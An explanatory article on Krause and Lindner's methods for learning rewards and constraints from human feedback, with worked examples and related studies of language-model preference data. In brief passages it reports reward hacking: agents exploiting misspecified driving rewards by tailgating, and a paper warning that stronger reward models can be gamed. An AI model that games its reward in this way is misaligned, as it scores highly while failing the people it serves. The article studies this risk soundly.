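# Andreas Krause on learning rewards and constraints from human feedback

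## Why objectives are learned from people, and what Krause's group set out to do

Andreas Krause is a machine learning researcher and professor at ETH Zurich, where he heads the Learning & Adaptive Systems Group. Between 2021 and 2023, he and several co-authors released four methods for teaching an automated system what people want when nobody can write the objective down correctly. David Lindner, then a doctoral student at ETH, was the first author of all four. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

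This works well when a good score already exists. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists chess, Go, video games, data-centre cooling and sorting algorithms among the successes. Each has a measurable target, such as whether the agent won or how long a program took. Driving has no such score. Suppose engineers want a car to reach its destination quickly, stay in its lane and keep its distance from other cars. If they reward only early arrival, because travel time is easy to measure, the highest-scoring behaviour may well include tailgating and cutting across lanes. These faults come from what the engineers left out of the reward, since the training worked correctly and the agent maximised the reward it was given.

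The obvious fix is to subtract points for bad driving, but then somebody has to choose the numbers. Suppose each minute saved earns 3 points and each dangerously close pass loses 5. A close pass that saves two minutes then raises the total score, although one that saves only a minute lowers it. This deduction is a penalty, and enough reward can always outweigh it. A constraint is a limit that the car must respect however much reward it would get for breaking it. Drivers seem to treat a safe distance more like a constraint than like something they can trade for time, though they would struggle to say exactly where the limit lies.

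Specialists get these numbers wrong too. Lindner cites a review by Knox and colleagues of reward functions from research on autonomous driving. Many of the functions failed basic consistency checks. Some missed important attributes of good driving or had loopholes that an agent could exploit. Others contained extra terms, meant to guide the learner, that could lead to unsafe behaviour.

People can often recognise good driving without being able to write a formula for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the agent instead learns the objective from people's judgements or demonstrations. This takes people's time, which is why much of Krause and Lindner's work is about learning from few questions.

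### The basic terms

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the car can be in), a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. It also has a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

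A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, possibly with some randomness. The return of a policy π is the total discounted reward that it collects on average:

G(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, one point at every step forever adds up to 10 points.

Krause's group studies the problem where a true reward function describes what people want, but the agent cannot see it. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agent can learn from queries to a person. The agent asks the person, for example, to rate one drive or compare two, and uses the answer to update a reward model, its estimate of the true reward function. After enough queries, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm computes the best policy according to the reward model.

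The test of success is regret, G(π\*) − G(π), where G is a policy's return under the true reward, π\* is the best possible policy, and π is the learned one. Regret does not measure the accuracy of the reward model, so a model can be badly wrong about situations that no sensible policy would enter and still produce a car with zero regret.

Computing regret requires the true reward function, which is unavailable in practice. Researchers therefore write a reward function themselves, hide it from the agent, and have a program answer the queries in place of a person. All the experiments in the 2021 paper work this way, so their regret figures hold for a respondent whose answers follow the rule the researchers assumed. Real people may not follow that rule.

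### From answers to rewards

Ratings are the most direct kind of answer, but they are hard to interpret. As Lindner notes, the scale is often arbitrary and can shift over time, so a 7 given in the morning may not match a 7 given in the afternoon. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person only says which of two drives is better. But comparisons don't give the agent the numbers it needs.

The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Paul Christiano and colleagues used when they popularised learning rewards from comparisons. Let d be the total reward of drive A minus the total reward of drive B. The model then gives

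P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The right-hand side is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the two drives are equally good, d = 0 and the probability is 50%. If A is better by 2.2 points, e^(−2.2) is about 0.11 and the person prefers A about 90% of the time. If the gap is half that, 1.1 points, the probability falls to 75%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same two percentages to describe noisy answers, with a person half as sensitive to the difference between two behaviours picking the better one 75% of the time instead of 90%.

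To learn from real answers, one looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences count, adding 100 points to every drive does not change the predicted choices. The text therefore treats a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measure. Comparisons can show that one drive is better than another, but judging whether either is safe enough also requires someone to set a threshold.

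What the model learns also depends on which pairs people see. If every rejected drive ends in a crash, the agent learns to avoid crashes but learns very little about following distance.

The Bradley-Terry model also simplifies how people choose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind it. Preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single number captures how much a person values each option. Only the difference between two options' numbers affects the choice between them. Answers are independent across pairs and don't depend on who gives them. These assumptions often fail in practice. If one passenger cares about time and another about comfort, a model fitted to their pooled answers may describe neither passenger.

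Agents can also learn from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches an expert and infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Infinitely many reward functions would do so. For example, if every action in every state earns the same reward, any way of driving is optimal, including the expert's. Methods therefore need further assumptions to choose among them. They also need someone who can perform the task, and Lindner points out that the quality of the demonstrations limits the quality of the inferred reward.

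### Krause, Lindner and their collaborators

Krause received a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2008 and was an assistant professor at Caltech before moving to Zurich, according to a biography from L4DC, a conference on learning for dynamics and control. Falling Walls' *Andreas Krause*, a profile from a science foundation, describes the group's subject as reliable decision-making from data under uncertainty. Krause's work with Lindner draws on this background, borrowing methods from multi-armed bandits, which are problems of choosing among options with unknown payoffs, and from Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. The central question in both fields is which measurement to make next when each one takes time or resources, and in the work with Lindner the measurement is usually a question to a person.

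Krause and Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research Cambridge were Lindner's doctoral advisors. In the thesis, Lindner calls Sebastian Tschiatschek of the University of Vienna a de facto third advisor. Giorgia Ramponi of the ETH AI Center co-wrote the paper on exploring to infer an expert's reward, and Matteo Turchetta, Kamil Ciosek and Cynthia Chen each worked on one of the others. Krause co-wrote all four papers and is listed last on three, where machine learning papers usually put the senior researcher. Microsoft's joint research centre with Swiss universities helped fund at least three of the four.

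The 2023 thesis brings the four papers together. Its two questions are how reinforcement learning from human feedback can work with less data, and how an agent can learn constraints as well as rewards from people. Krause examined the thesis, with Hofmann and Dorsa Sadigh as co-examiners. Sadigh and colleagues had built the driving simulator that two of the papers use.

On the first question, Lindner argues that the usual techniques for choosing what to ask do not carry over directly from other kinds of machine learning, because they typically aim at an accurate model, whereas here the aim is a good policy. The agent must also produce the behaviour that people will judge, while in most other settings the examples already exist. On the second, Lindner argues that people rarely want to maximise safety, comfort and speed all at once. They want to arrive quickly while driving safely, which is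 a reward with a constraint.

### What the authors say about safety

Krause's group makes only brief claims about safety, mostly in a few sentences at the end of each paper. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues wrote that learned reward models would probably help to make reinforcement learning more robust and safe, but that malicious actors could misuse such systems. The passage closest to the driving problem is in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022), which suggests that methods that learn about preferences from few samples "could help to avoid misspecified objectives", and that a focus on constraints might make the results more robust and easier to interpret. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) also mention misuse and are likewise optimistic that such methods will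 lead to safer systems overall.

These are expectations, and the authors describe them that way. The experiments measure narrower things: how many samples a method needs, how much regret remains, and in some cases whether the chosen behaviour respects the limits.

Lindner gives a more ambitious motive in *David Lindner*, a profile page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Lindner writes that many existential risks from AI come from the difficulty of specifying objectives for very capable systems. Learning from human preferences would help, in Lindner's view, but only if it scales and stays competitive, so it must need less data. The reasoning seems to be that developers will not adopt a safer method that requires far more human labour.

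In the ETH Board's interview *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration*, which followed the award of the 2021 Rössler Prize, Krause says that reliability means something different in each application and that learning algorithms should not behave unexpectedly, as when a sticker on a road sign defeats a car's image recognition. In ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, an interview about the 2023 open letter that called for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, Krause asks for fundamental research on safer AI but objects to mixing serious risks such as misinformation with "science fiction", meaning machines that take over the world. Neither interview discusses how to specify an objective. The view that learned objectives can be safer than handwritten ones comes from papers that Krause co-wrote, and the argument from existential risk is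 Lindner's own.

### Choosing a method

Which of the four methods suits a given project depends mainly on what is unknown and on what people can supply.

| What is unknown | What people can supply | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Ratings or comparisons of behaviour | Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) |
| The limits, with the reward known | Verdicts on options that the agent tries out | Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL) |
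| The reward, and how the environment responds to actions | An expert's choice of action in the states that the agent visits | Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AceIRL) |
| The limits, and what the demonstrators were trying to achieve | Safe demonstrations | Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL) |

The engineers can start by checking whether any part of the objective is easy to write down. For the car, travel time is easy to specify, so they can keep it as the reward and use human feedback only to learn the limits. ACOL or CoCoRL would suit this case. If even the goal is hard to state, they need a method that learns a reward.

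The methods also differ in where they let the agent make mistakes. Lindner and colleagues let ACOL try unsafe controllers while it learns, assuming this happens in a simulator, and require only the final choice to respect the limits. IDRL assumes that the agent can easily interact with its environment. AceIRL has the agent explore with no safety limit on where it goes. None of this would be acceptable on a public road. CoCoRL can start from recordings of people who drove safely, so it is the natural candidate when trial and error is too dangerous, provided that such recordings exist.

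These methods can be combined. Researchers often learn rewards by fitting a first model to demonstrations and then refining it with other feedback. Lindner proposes doing the same for constraints, using CoCoRL first and then ACOL, but leaves this to future work.

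## Choosing which questions to ask about an unknown reward

If even the goal is hard to write down, the agent has to learn the reward by asking people, who will answer only a limited number of questions. Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), which Lindner and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, is a method for choosing those questions. It builds on Lindner's point that the agent needs a good policy rather than an accurate reward model, and the two aims often lead to different questions.

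Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for someone on a small grid. The robot can take only four steps, walls block some routes, and more food is always better. The grid holds a cherry, an apple, some corn and a pear, and the robot can ask the person to rate any of them. Only two routes could turn out to be best. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one adds the apple and the other adds the corn. The person's opinion of cherries and pears therefore doesn't affect which route the robot should take. A robot using IDRL asks only about the apple and the corn, while one trying to learn the whole reward function asks about all four foods.

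### How IDRL picks a question

The agent needs a reward model that gives both a best guess and a range of plausible rewards for each state. Lindner and colleagues use a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it after every answer. The agent then repeats four steps.

1. It draws a few reward functions at random from the current distribution and computes a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies, and each would be a sensible choice if its reward function were the true one.
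2. It finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. It asks the query whose answer should reveal most about that difference.
4. It updates the reward model with the answer.

When the questions run out, the agent computes its final policy from the average of the remaining reward functions.

Steps 2 and 3 have exact definitions. Let D be the answers so far and Ĝ(π) the agent's belief about the return of policy π, which is a probability distribution rather than a single number. The agent chooses

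(π₁, π₂) = argmax over π, π′ of H(Ĝ(π) − Ĝ(π′) | D)

q\* = argmax over q of I(Ĝ(π₁) − Ĝ(π₂); (q, ŷ) | D)

"Argmax" means the choice that makes the expression largest. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is. I is information gain, how much the agent expects that entropy to fall after getting the answer ŷ to query q.

Lindner and colleagues give two reasons not to choose the questions that reveal the most about which policy is best. The agent would have to track the probability that each possible policy is best, which is usually infeasible. It could also waste questions on distinguishing two policies with almost the same return, when either would do.

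The formulas become simpler if the reward model is a Gaussian process. Such a model treats the rewards of any group of states as jointly Gaussian, and a function known as a kernel sets how closely the rewards of two states are related. One rating can then improve the estimates for similar states too. A policy's return is a weighted sum of state rewards, with weights that reflect how often the policy visits each state, so the difference between two returns is also Gaussian. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance σ² is ½ log(2πeσ²), which depends only on the variance. The agent can therefore work with variances directly:

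(π₁, π₂) = argmax over π, π′ of Var[Ĝ(π) − Ĝ(π′) | D]

q\* = argmin over q of Var[Ĝ(π₁) − Ĝ(π₂) | D ∪ {(q, ŷ)}]

The agent picks the pair with the largest variance, then asks the question that will reduce that variance the most. In a Gaussian process, the remaining variance does not depend on the person's answer, so the agent can compute it before asking.

In the food example, suppose the four ratings are independent, each has a prior variance of 1, and there is no discounting. The cherry appears in both returns and cancels out, so the difference between them is the apple's reward minus the corn's, which has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. A noiseless rating of the apple cuts this to 1, and a noiseless rating of the corn then cuts it to 0, so the robot knows which route is better. Rating the cherry or the pear would leave the variance at 2. A rule that selects the most uncertain food would not favor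 the apple over the pear, because every food starts with the same variance.

The same calculation works for ratings of whole clips of behaviour, which add up the rewards of several states, and for comparisons, which subtract one total from another. It is an approximation for comparisons with an either/or answer, because the Gaussian process version replaces the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry model with a straight line.

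### Results with simulated answers

In all these tests, a program answered the queries in place of a person. The largest gains came in two environments, Swimmer-Corridor and Ant-Corridor, where a simulated robot has to move along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. The program rated short clips of movement, and each method could make 20 queries.

| Rule for choosing queries | Regret, Swimmer | Regret, Ant | Running time |
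|---|---|---|---|
| IDRL, new candidate policies for every query | 2.4 | 2.2 | about 40 hours |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 | about 20 hours (Swimmer), 10 hours (Ant) |
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2 to 3 hours |

Choosing the questions that would give the most information about the reward did no better than choosing at random. That rule spread its questions over the whole corridor, including parts that the robot had not yet learned to reach. IDRL first asked about clips near the starting point, then about clips farther along the corridor as the learned policy got farther.

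In several smaller environments, IDRL's reward model usually had a larger average error across all states than those of the other methods, even though IDRL's policies were better.

Elsewhere the results were weaker. In a simple driving simulator, using comparisons between pairs of drives, IDRL only slightly outperformed plain information gain. Lindner and colleagues then built a version with a neural network as the reward model and tested it on eight standard control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 1,400 comparisons each. On average it learned good policies faster than the alternatives. It was clearly ahead on a hopping robot, about level on a walking one, and worse than random queries on HalfCheetah, a running robot. HalfCheetah was the only task on which the researchers had tuned the method's settings, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain that result. They suspect that much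 of the variation came from which queries were available.

The main practical drawback is computing time. Each new set of candidate policies requires solving several reinforcement learning problems, and the neural network version took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the alternatives. The extra computing time is probably worthwhile when each answer takes a specialist's time. If volunteers can answer quickly, it may be simpler to ask more questions, chosen at random.

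### Why a good policy can hide a poor reward model

IDRL asks fewer questions by leaving parts of the reward function unlearned, which becomes a problem when the environment changes. If someone removes a wall and the pear comes within reach, the robot has exact ratings for the apple and the corn but only its prior guess about the pear. Its new route may be bad, even though its old route had zero regret. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises. They suggest a future version that looks for good policies across a range of environments, which would presumably need more questions.

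Even in the original environment, the method identifies the best policy only if that policy is among the candidates. If the random draws miss it, the agent may use its questions to decide between two mediocre policies.

Later work by other researchers shows the converse case, in which a better reward model does not produce a better policy. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, estimated the uncertainty of a neural reward model with less computation by tracking about 200 numbers instead of every parameter in the network. With 60 queries per task, almost all with simulated answers, their models predicted new preferences as well as or better than four established alternatives, and trained about five times faster than an ensemble (a group of separately trained models). But policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly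 across all the methods.

### Choosing pairs of answers for language models

Developers of language models face the same shortage of human judgements. They typically ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better, and train the model on many thousands of such pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), with Krause as last author, describes a system for choosing the pairs. The paper appeared at ICML, another large machine learning conference.

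For each prompt, each of 30 openly available language models generates an answer. An ensemble of small neural networks, all attached to one fixed language model, scores every answer. The average of their scores is the estimated reward, and the spread between them is the uncertainty. A selection rule picks two answers, a judge decides which is better, and the ensemble trains on the result before the next batch of prompts. The judge is a language model that rates each answer for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions.

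Suppose the ensemble scores answer A at 2 ± 0.5, D at −2 ± 0.5, and both B and C at 0 ± 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that B beats C ranges from 2% to 98%, while the chance that A beats D is between 95% and 99%. An existing rule called InfoMax picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, B and C. Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules that instead favor pairs with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer has the highest plausible chance of beating the other, here A and D. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random plausible score for every answer and takes the answer with the highest score, then draws new scores and takes the answer with the lowest. It would usually pick A and D too.

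The researchers tested each rule by training an 8-billion-parameter language model on the pairs that rule selected. They measured the model's average gain on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and how highly a judge rates the answers. They also trained a separate reward model on the same pairs and tested how well it distinguished good answers from bad ones.

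| Rule for choosing pairs | Mean benchmark gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Large gap, random draws (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large gap, highest plausible chance (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The most uncertain pairs gave the smallest benchmark gain in the table, although they were adequate for training a reward model. Melikidze and colleagues found that InfoMax tended to choose small, older models, whose answers vary a lot in quality. Its preferred answers averaged only 3.7 out of 5 and its rejected ones 3.2, compared with 4.8 and 2.0 for DRTS. A pair like A and D gives the language model a clear contrast to learn from, even though the judge's verdict is easy to predict. DeltaQwen goes further by pairing a large model's answer with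 a small one's and assuming that the large model's is better, without consulting a judge. It had the best benchmark results but produced the worst reward model.

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better benchmark results than 60,000 random ones. These methods need fewer judgements, but the system still has to generate 30 answers to each prompt.

Some of the main scores look too high. When the researchers reran the two new methods with five random seeds, the average benchmark gains fell to 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still well above random pairs. The reward-model gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairs in the main comparison. The evidence that the new methods produce better language models is therefore fairly solid, unlike the evidence for better reward models.

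No person judged the pairs. On one benchmark with human annotations, the judge's ratings agreed with people's 62.7% of the time. When the researchers replaced this judge with a dedicated reward model that scored higher on the reward-model test, the resulting language models were significantly worse. They warn that stronger reward models may increase the risk of reward hacking, in which a system finds ways to score highly without doing what people want. They recommend safety-focused evaluations and monitoring for failures of the reward model.

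These experiments did not test IDRL. InfoMax resembles the rule that IDRL beat in the corridors, because both select the queries with the most uncertainty. IDRL reduces uncertainty only where it affects the choice between promising policies. Applying it here would mean training several candidate language models on different plausible rewards and asking about the answers that best separate them, which would take a great deal of compute.

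All the rules that use the ensemble depend on its uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026), also from Krause's group, compared common ways of producing such estimates and found that the size and earlier training of the underlying language model mattered most. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models, and would probably have done better with models already trained to predict preferences. ActiveUltraFeedback sensibly starts from one of these, so it can already predict fairly well which answers people like before it asks anything. In a specialist field with no such model, the savings could be smaller.

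### Guarantees and real users

Neither IDRL nor ActiveUltraFeedback comes with a proof of how many questions it needs. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove a bound on sample complexity, the number of questions needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Their goal is to correctly predict the better answer in every pair of a given set. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that no pair is exactly tied.

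They argue that a wide range of uncertainty is harmless if every value in it favours the same answer, but that a pair with a narrow range is still worth asking about if the range includes a tie. Their simpler method therefore asks about the pair whose range extends furthest past the tie point. They compare it with a rule that uses only the width of the range, in a case with d unrelated pairs, where one has a small gap ε and the rest are easy. The width rule needs on the order of d/ε² answers, and theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

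This is the opposite of DRTS and DeltaUCB, which avoid close pairs. The methods have different goals. Close pairs matter if the reward model must rank everything correctly. Zhao and Jun think it should, because a model that only identifies the best answer may confuse the second and third. IDRL would not try to resolve that confusion unless it affected the policy. Zhao and Jun say it is still an open question how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

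Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested targeted questions on real people. Their method starts from demonstrations, which usually teach some features of a task well and others badly. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep the mug upright but forget to keep it away from people. The robot keeps what it learned about the features taught well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and then asks the person comparison questions chosen by information gain. Because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, most of the comparisons concern those features. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

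Twelve participants each answered 10 questions per task in a simulated version of the coffee problem. Both the adjusted starting beliefs and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. Participants found the questions easier to answer with an explanation, although they did not significantly prefer having one. Some disliked concentrating on a single feature when they wanted to balance several. Simulations suggest this concern was justified when only one feature had been neglected. In that case, performance with explanations rose at first and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

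The study was easier than real use because the researchers told participants what the robot should achieve and gave the method the correct list of neglected features. The results show that people can convey an assigned objective in a few answers, which is easier than working out what they themselves want. When Zhou and Biyik trained their reward models on crowd-sourced human labels, none of the methods they compared predicted the labels well. They attribute this to disagreement among the annotators, since their own method assumes that all the answers come from one person with one set of preferences.

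## Finding the best option when the limits are unknown

When the goal is easy to write down, people only need to teach the agent the limits. In a 2022 ICML paper, Lindner and colleagues framed this as a search problem called constrained linear best-arm identification. In bandit research, "arm" usually means an option.

Suppose a manufacturer has a finite list of controllers, programs that can each drive the car. A vector x of d measured features describes each one, for example how often it speeds and how close it gets to other cars. Its reward is θᵀx, a weighted sum of the features, and the manufacturer knows the weights θ. A second weighted sum, φᵀx, measures how dangerous or unpleasant the drive is, and a controller is permitted if this value is no higher than a limit τ. The manufacturer doesn't know φ, but each trial of a controller gives its value of φᵀx plus some random noise. The aim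 is to find

x\* = argmax of θᵀx over all x in the list with φᵀx ≤ τ

in as few trials as possible. Because the trials are simulated, they may include forbidden controllers.

### How ACOL chooses its trials

Testing one controller also gives information about others, because the constraint is a weighted sum of features they share. Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL) uses this information by repeating four steps.

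1. The agent estimates φ from the trials and computes an interval for every option that very probably contains its true constraint value.
2. It sets aside the options whose whole interval lies above the limit, which are surely forbidden, and those whose whole interval lies within it, which are surely permitted.
3. It discards every option that earns less than the best surely permitted one.
4. It runs new trials, chosen to shrink the widest intervals among the options that are left.

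When no options are left to test, the agent returns the one with the highest reward among those it knows are permitted. Like IDRL, ACOL asks only questions that could change the decision. For example, once it knows that a faster controller is permitted, it doesn't need to check whether a slower one is.

One of the test problems in Lindner and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. It has ten options, evenly spaced from 0 to 1 (0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on). Each option's reward equals its number, and its constraint value is that number times an unknown slope, whose true value is 1. The limit on the constraint value is 0.25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The best option is therefore 2/9 (about 0.222), since 3/9 is over the limit.

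Suppose the agent tries option 1, which is clearly forbidden. The result measures the slope with an error of about 0.05, so a plain two-sigma interval, centred for simplicity on the true slope, runs from 0.9 to 1.1. This one trial is enough to show that option 2/9 is permitted, because its constraint value lies between 0.2 and 0.244, and that option 3/9 is forbidden, because its constraint value lies between 0.3 and 0.367.

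If the agent tries only option 2/9, the same noise is much larger relative to the quantity being measured, so the error in the slope is 0.05 ÷ (2/9) = 0.225 per trial. The agent then needs about 13 trials before the upper end of the interval for 2/9 falls below 0.25. These figures are an illustration rather than the paper's own calculation, and ACOL's intervals are wider. But because 2/9 is the most informative permitted option, they show that staying within the limits while learning can take about 13 trials instead of 1. In the paper's experiment on this problem, a method that chose only options certain to be permitted, once it had found one, was also much slower than ACOL's greedy variant.

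That variant, G-ACOL, picks one trial at a time, testing the undecided option with the widest interval. The original ACOL plans its trials in rounds and discards the earlier results after each round, which lets it use the standard intervals for trials planned in advance. These are narrower, by a factor of about √d, than the standard intervals for trials chosen in response to earlier results. G-ACOL keeps all its data and can stop at any moment, but it needed more trials than ACOL when run with guaranteed intervals.

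### How many trials any method needs

Lindner and colleagues also prove a lower bound, a number of trials that no method can beat. To state it, shift the scale so that the limit is 0 and |φᵀx| is an option's distance from the limit. Let w be the share of trials that goes to each option, and let A be the sum of w(x)·xxᵀ over all options. Then xᵀA⁻¹x measures how uncertain the constraint value of x remains under that plan. The difficulty of a problem is

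H = min over w of max over x of xᵀA⁻¹x / (φᵀx)²

The maximum covers only the best permitted option and those with at least as much reward, because the agent has to confirm that the best option is permitted and rule out any with more reward. With noise of variance 1 and an allowed error probability δ, any method needs at least 2·log(1/(2.4δ))·H trials on average. Because the distance is squared, an option half as far from the limit takes four times as many trials to classify.

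In the example, the hardest option to classify is 2/9, which is only 1/36 below the limit. The largest ratio of uncertainty to squared distance is 64 if every trial goes to option 1, and 1,296, about 20 times as large, if every trial goes to option 2/9. The trial counts, 1 and 13, differ by a smaller factor only because two-thirds of a trial has to be rounded up to 1.

H is at most d/C², where C is the distance from the limit to the closest option. It reaches that value when, for instance, all the options are equally close to the limit and a trial of one reveals nothing about the others. ACOL needs at most on the order of d/C² trials, apart from logarithmic factors, so no method can do much better on the hardest problems. The paper therefore describes ACOL as matching the lower bound in the worst case.

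A simpler method called G-Allocation, which reduces uncertainty about all the options evenly, also matches the worst case, so the result is weaker than it sounds. ACOL does better on easier problems. When Lindner and colleagues added features that didn't affect the limit, ACOL needed no extra trials, while G-Allocation and uniform sampling needed more and more.

### The driving test

For a more realistic test, Lindner and colleagues used Sadigh and colleagues' driving simulator, which has a three-lane road and one other car. Each controller is a sequence of 20 steering and acceleration commands computed in advance. The known reward measures how close the car stays to a target speed. The hidden constraint is that a weighted sum of driving faults may not exceed 1. The weights include 0.8 for getting too close to the other car, 0.5 for driving backwards, and 0.3 each for speeding and leaving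 the road.

Each simulated answer was just "permitted" or "forbidden", drawn at random with

P(forbidden) = (φᵀx + 1) / 2

where the constraint values are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with the limit at 0. A controller that is over the limit by 0.1 therefore gets the verdict "forbidden" only 55% of the time. By a two-sigma rule, it would take about 400 verdicts on that controller alone to tell this from an even split.

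ACOL needed about 100,000 trials to find the best permitted controller, which was fewer than the other methods with guarantees but still far too many human verdicts for one choice. When the researchers tuned the width of the intervals, the number fell to about 1,000, but the guarantee no longer held. The tuned methods still found the right controller every time, provided the intervals were not too narrow. The researchers could tell which widths were too narrow because they already knew the right controller, but a manufacturer would not know it.

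Tuning also weakens the case for ACOL's way of choosing trials. On one set of random problems, a simpler rule that tried the undecided option with the highest reward beat the tuned G-ACOL, although it did not do so consistently elsewhere.

The theory also assumes that the noise averages out over repeated trials, but a real person who watches the same drive twice will probably give the same verdict both times. The manufacturer would need to ask many different people, and would then learn an average of their limits.

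### Why the penalty had to be retuned

Experiments in the same simulator directly compared constraints with penalties. The penalised controller maximised θᵀx − cφᵀx, where c sets the size of the penalty, and the constrained controller maximised θᵀx subject to the limit. Both used the true φ, so the comparison concerns how to represent known preferences rather than how to learn them.

On the open road, a suitable value of the penalty c produced acceptable driving. Lindner and colleagues then changed the goal so that the car had to pull over to the right. The same penalty was now too strong, and the car failed to pull over. In another test, they kept the original goal but blocked the road with three vehicles. The penalty was then too weak, and the car tried to drive through them to keep up its speed. Without retuning, the constrained car pulled over safely in the first test and stopped in the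 second.

The penalty fails because c sets how much reward the car should give up to avoid danger, and the right value depends on how much reward it loses by driving safely. The reward for speed is −(v − 0.4)², so the car loses 0.16 points at every step it stands still. On an open road, it can keep its distance without stopping, so even a modest penalty is enough. On a blocked road, it has to stop, so the penalty must outweigh that loss. When the goal is to pull over, the reward depends on squared distance from the right-hand lane instead, and the value of c chosen for the speed reward has no particular meaning.

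Even after retuning, the smallest penalty that produced permitted driving earned less reward than the constraint in all three scenarios. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the limit is 1 and there are three controllers:

| Controller | Reward | Constraint value | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 10 − 2c |
| Moderate | 4 | 1 | 4 − c |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The moderate controller is the best permitted one, but no value of the penalty c gives it the highest score. The fast controller scores highest when c is below 5, and the parked one when c is above 5.

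In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove the same thing for a simple continuous problem. They argue that it is a general risk in deep learning, where objectives rarely have the convex shape that would rule it out. Penalties can also take repeated training runs to tune. In one of their examples, it took seven runs to find a penalty that removed half of a neural network's parameters, while a constrained method can do this in one. They add that lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning, whereas relaxing a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest. They still consider penalties suitable for soft preferences, and warn that a constraint satisfied in training may not hold on new data.

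The driving comparison covers only three scenarios and one set of weights, but the explanation is general enough to make the result believable. The explanation assumes that the limit itself does not change. If people want more distance between cars in heavy rain, a limit learned in dry weather will also be wrong.

### What ACOL leaves out

ACOL learns a single linear constraint, so good behavior in one respect can offset bad behavior in another. In the simulator, a car that keeps well away from others can speed more before it violates the constraint. If people see distance and speed as separate rules, ACOL would need a separate constraint for each. Lindner and colleagues expect their theory to extend to several constraints, but they did not work this out.

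The features also have to be known in advance. Those in the simulator do not include sudden braking, for example, so the model cannot directly represent a passenger's dislike of it. ACOL can only choose from the list of controllers it receives, so if they are all mediocre, its choice will be too. Lindner suggests in the thesis that the final step could instead run a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm to search for a new policy within the learned limits.

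Later research on bandits relaxes some of these assumptions. Das and Basu (2024), in *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints*, allow several unknown linear constraints and an unknown reward. Each trial returns a noisy reward and a noisy value for every constraint. In one of their examples, shifting a constraint by 0.005 changes the best answer and pushes the number of trials needed into the tens of thousands, so they look for an answer within a chosen distance of the best. Their answer gives each option a probability of being used, and the constraints apply to the average over those probabilities. Constraining the average may be fine for a recommendation system, but a car could meet such a constraint while using a dangerous controller on one trip in ten.

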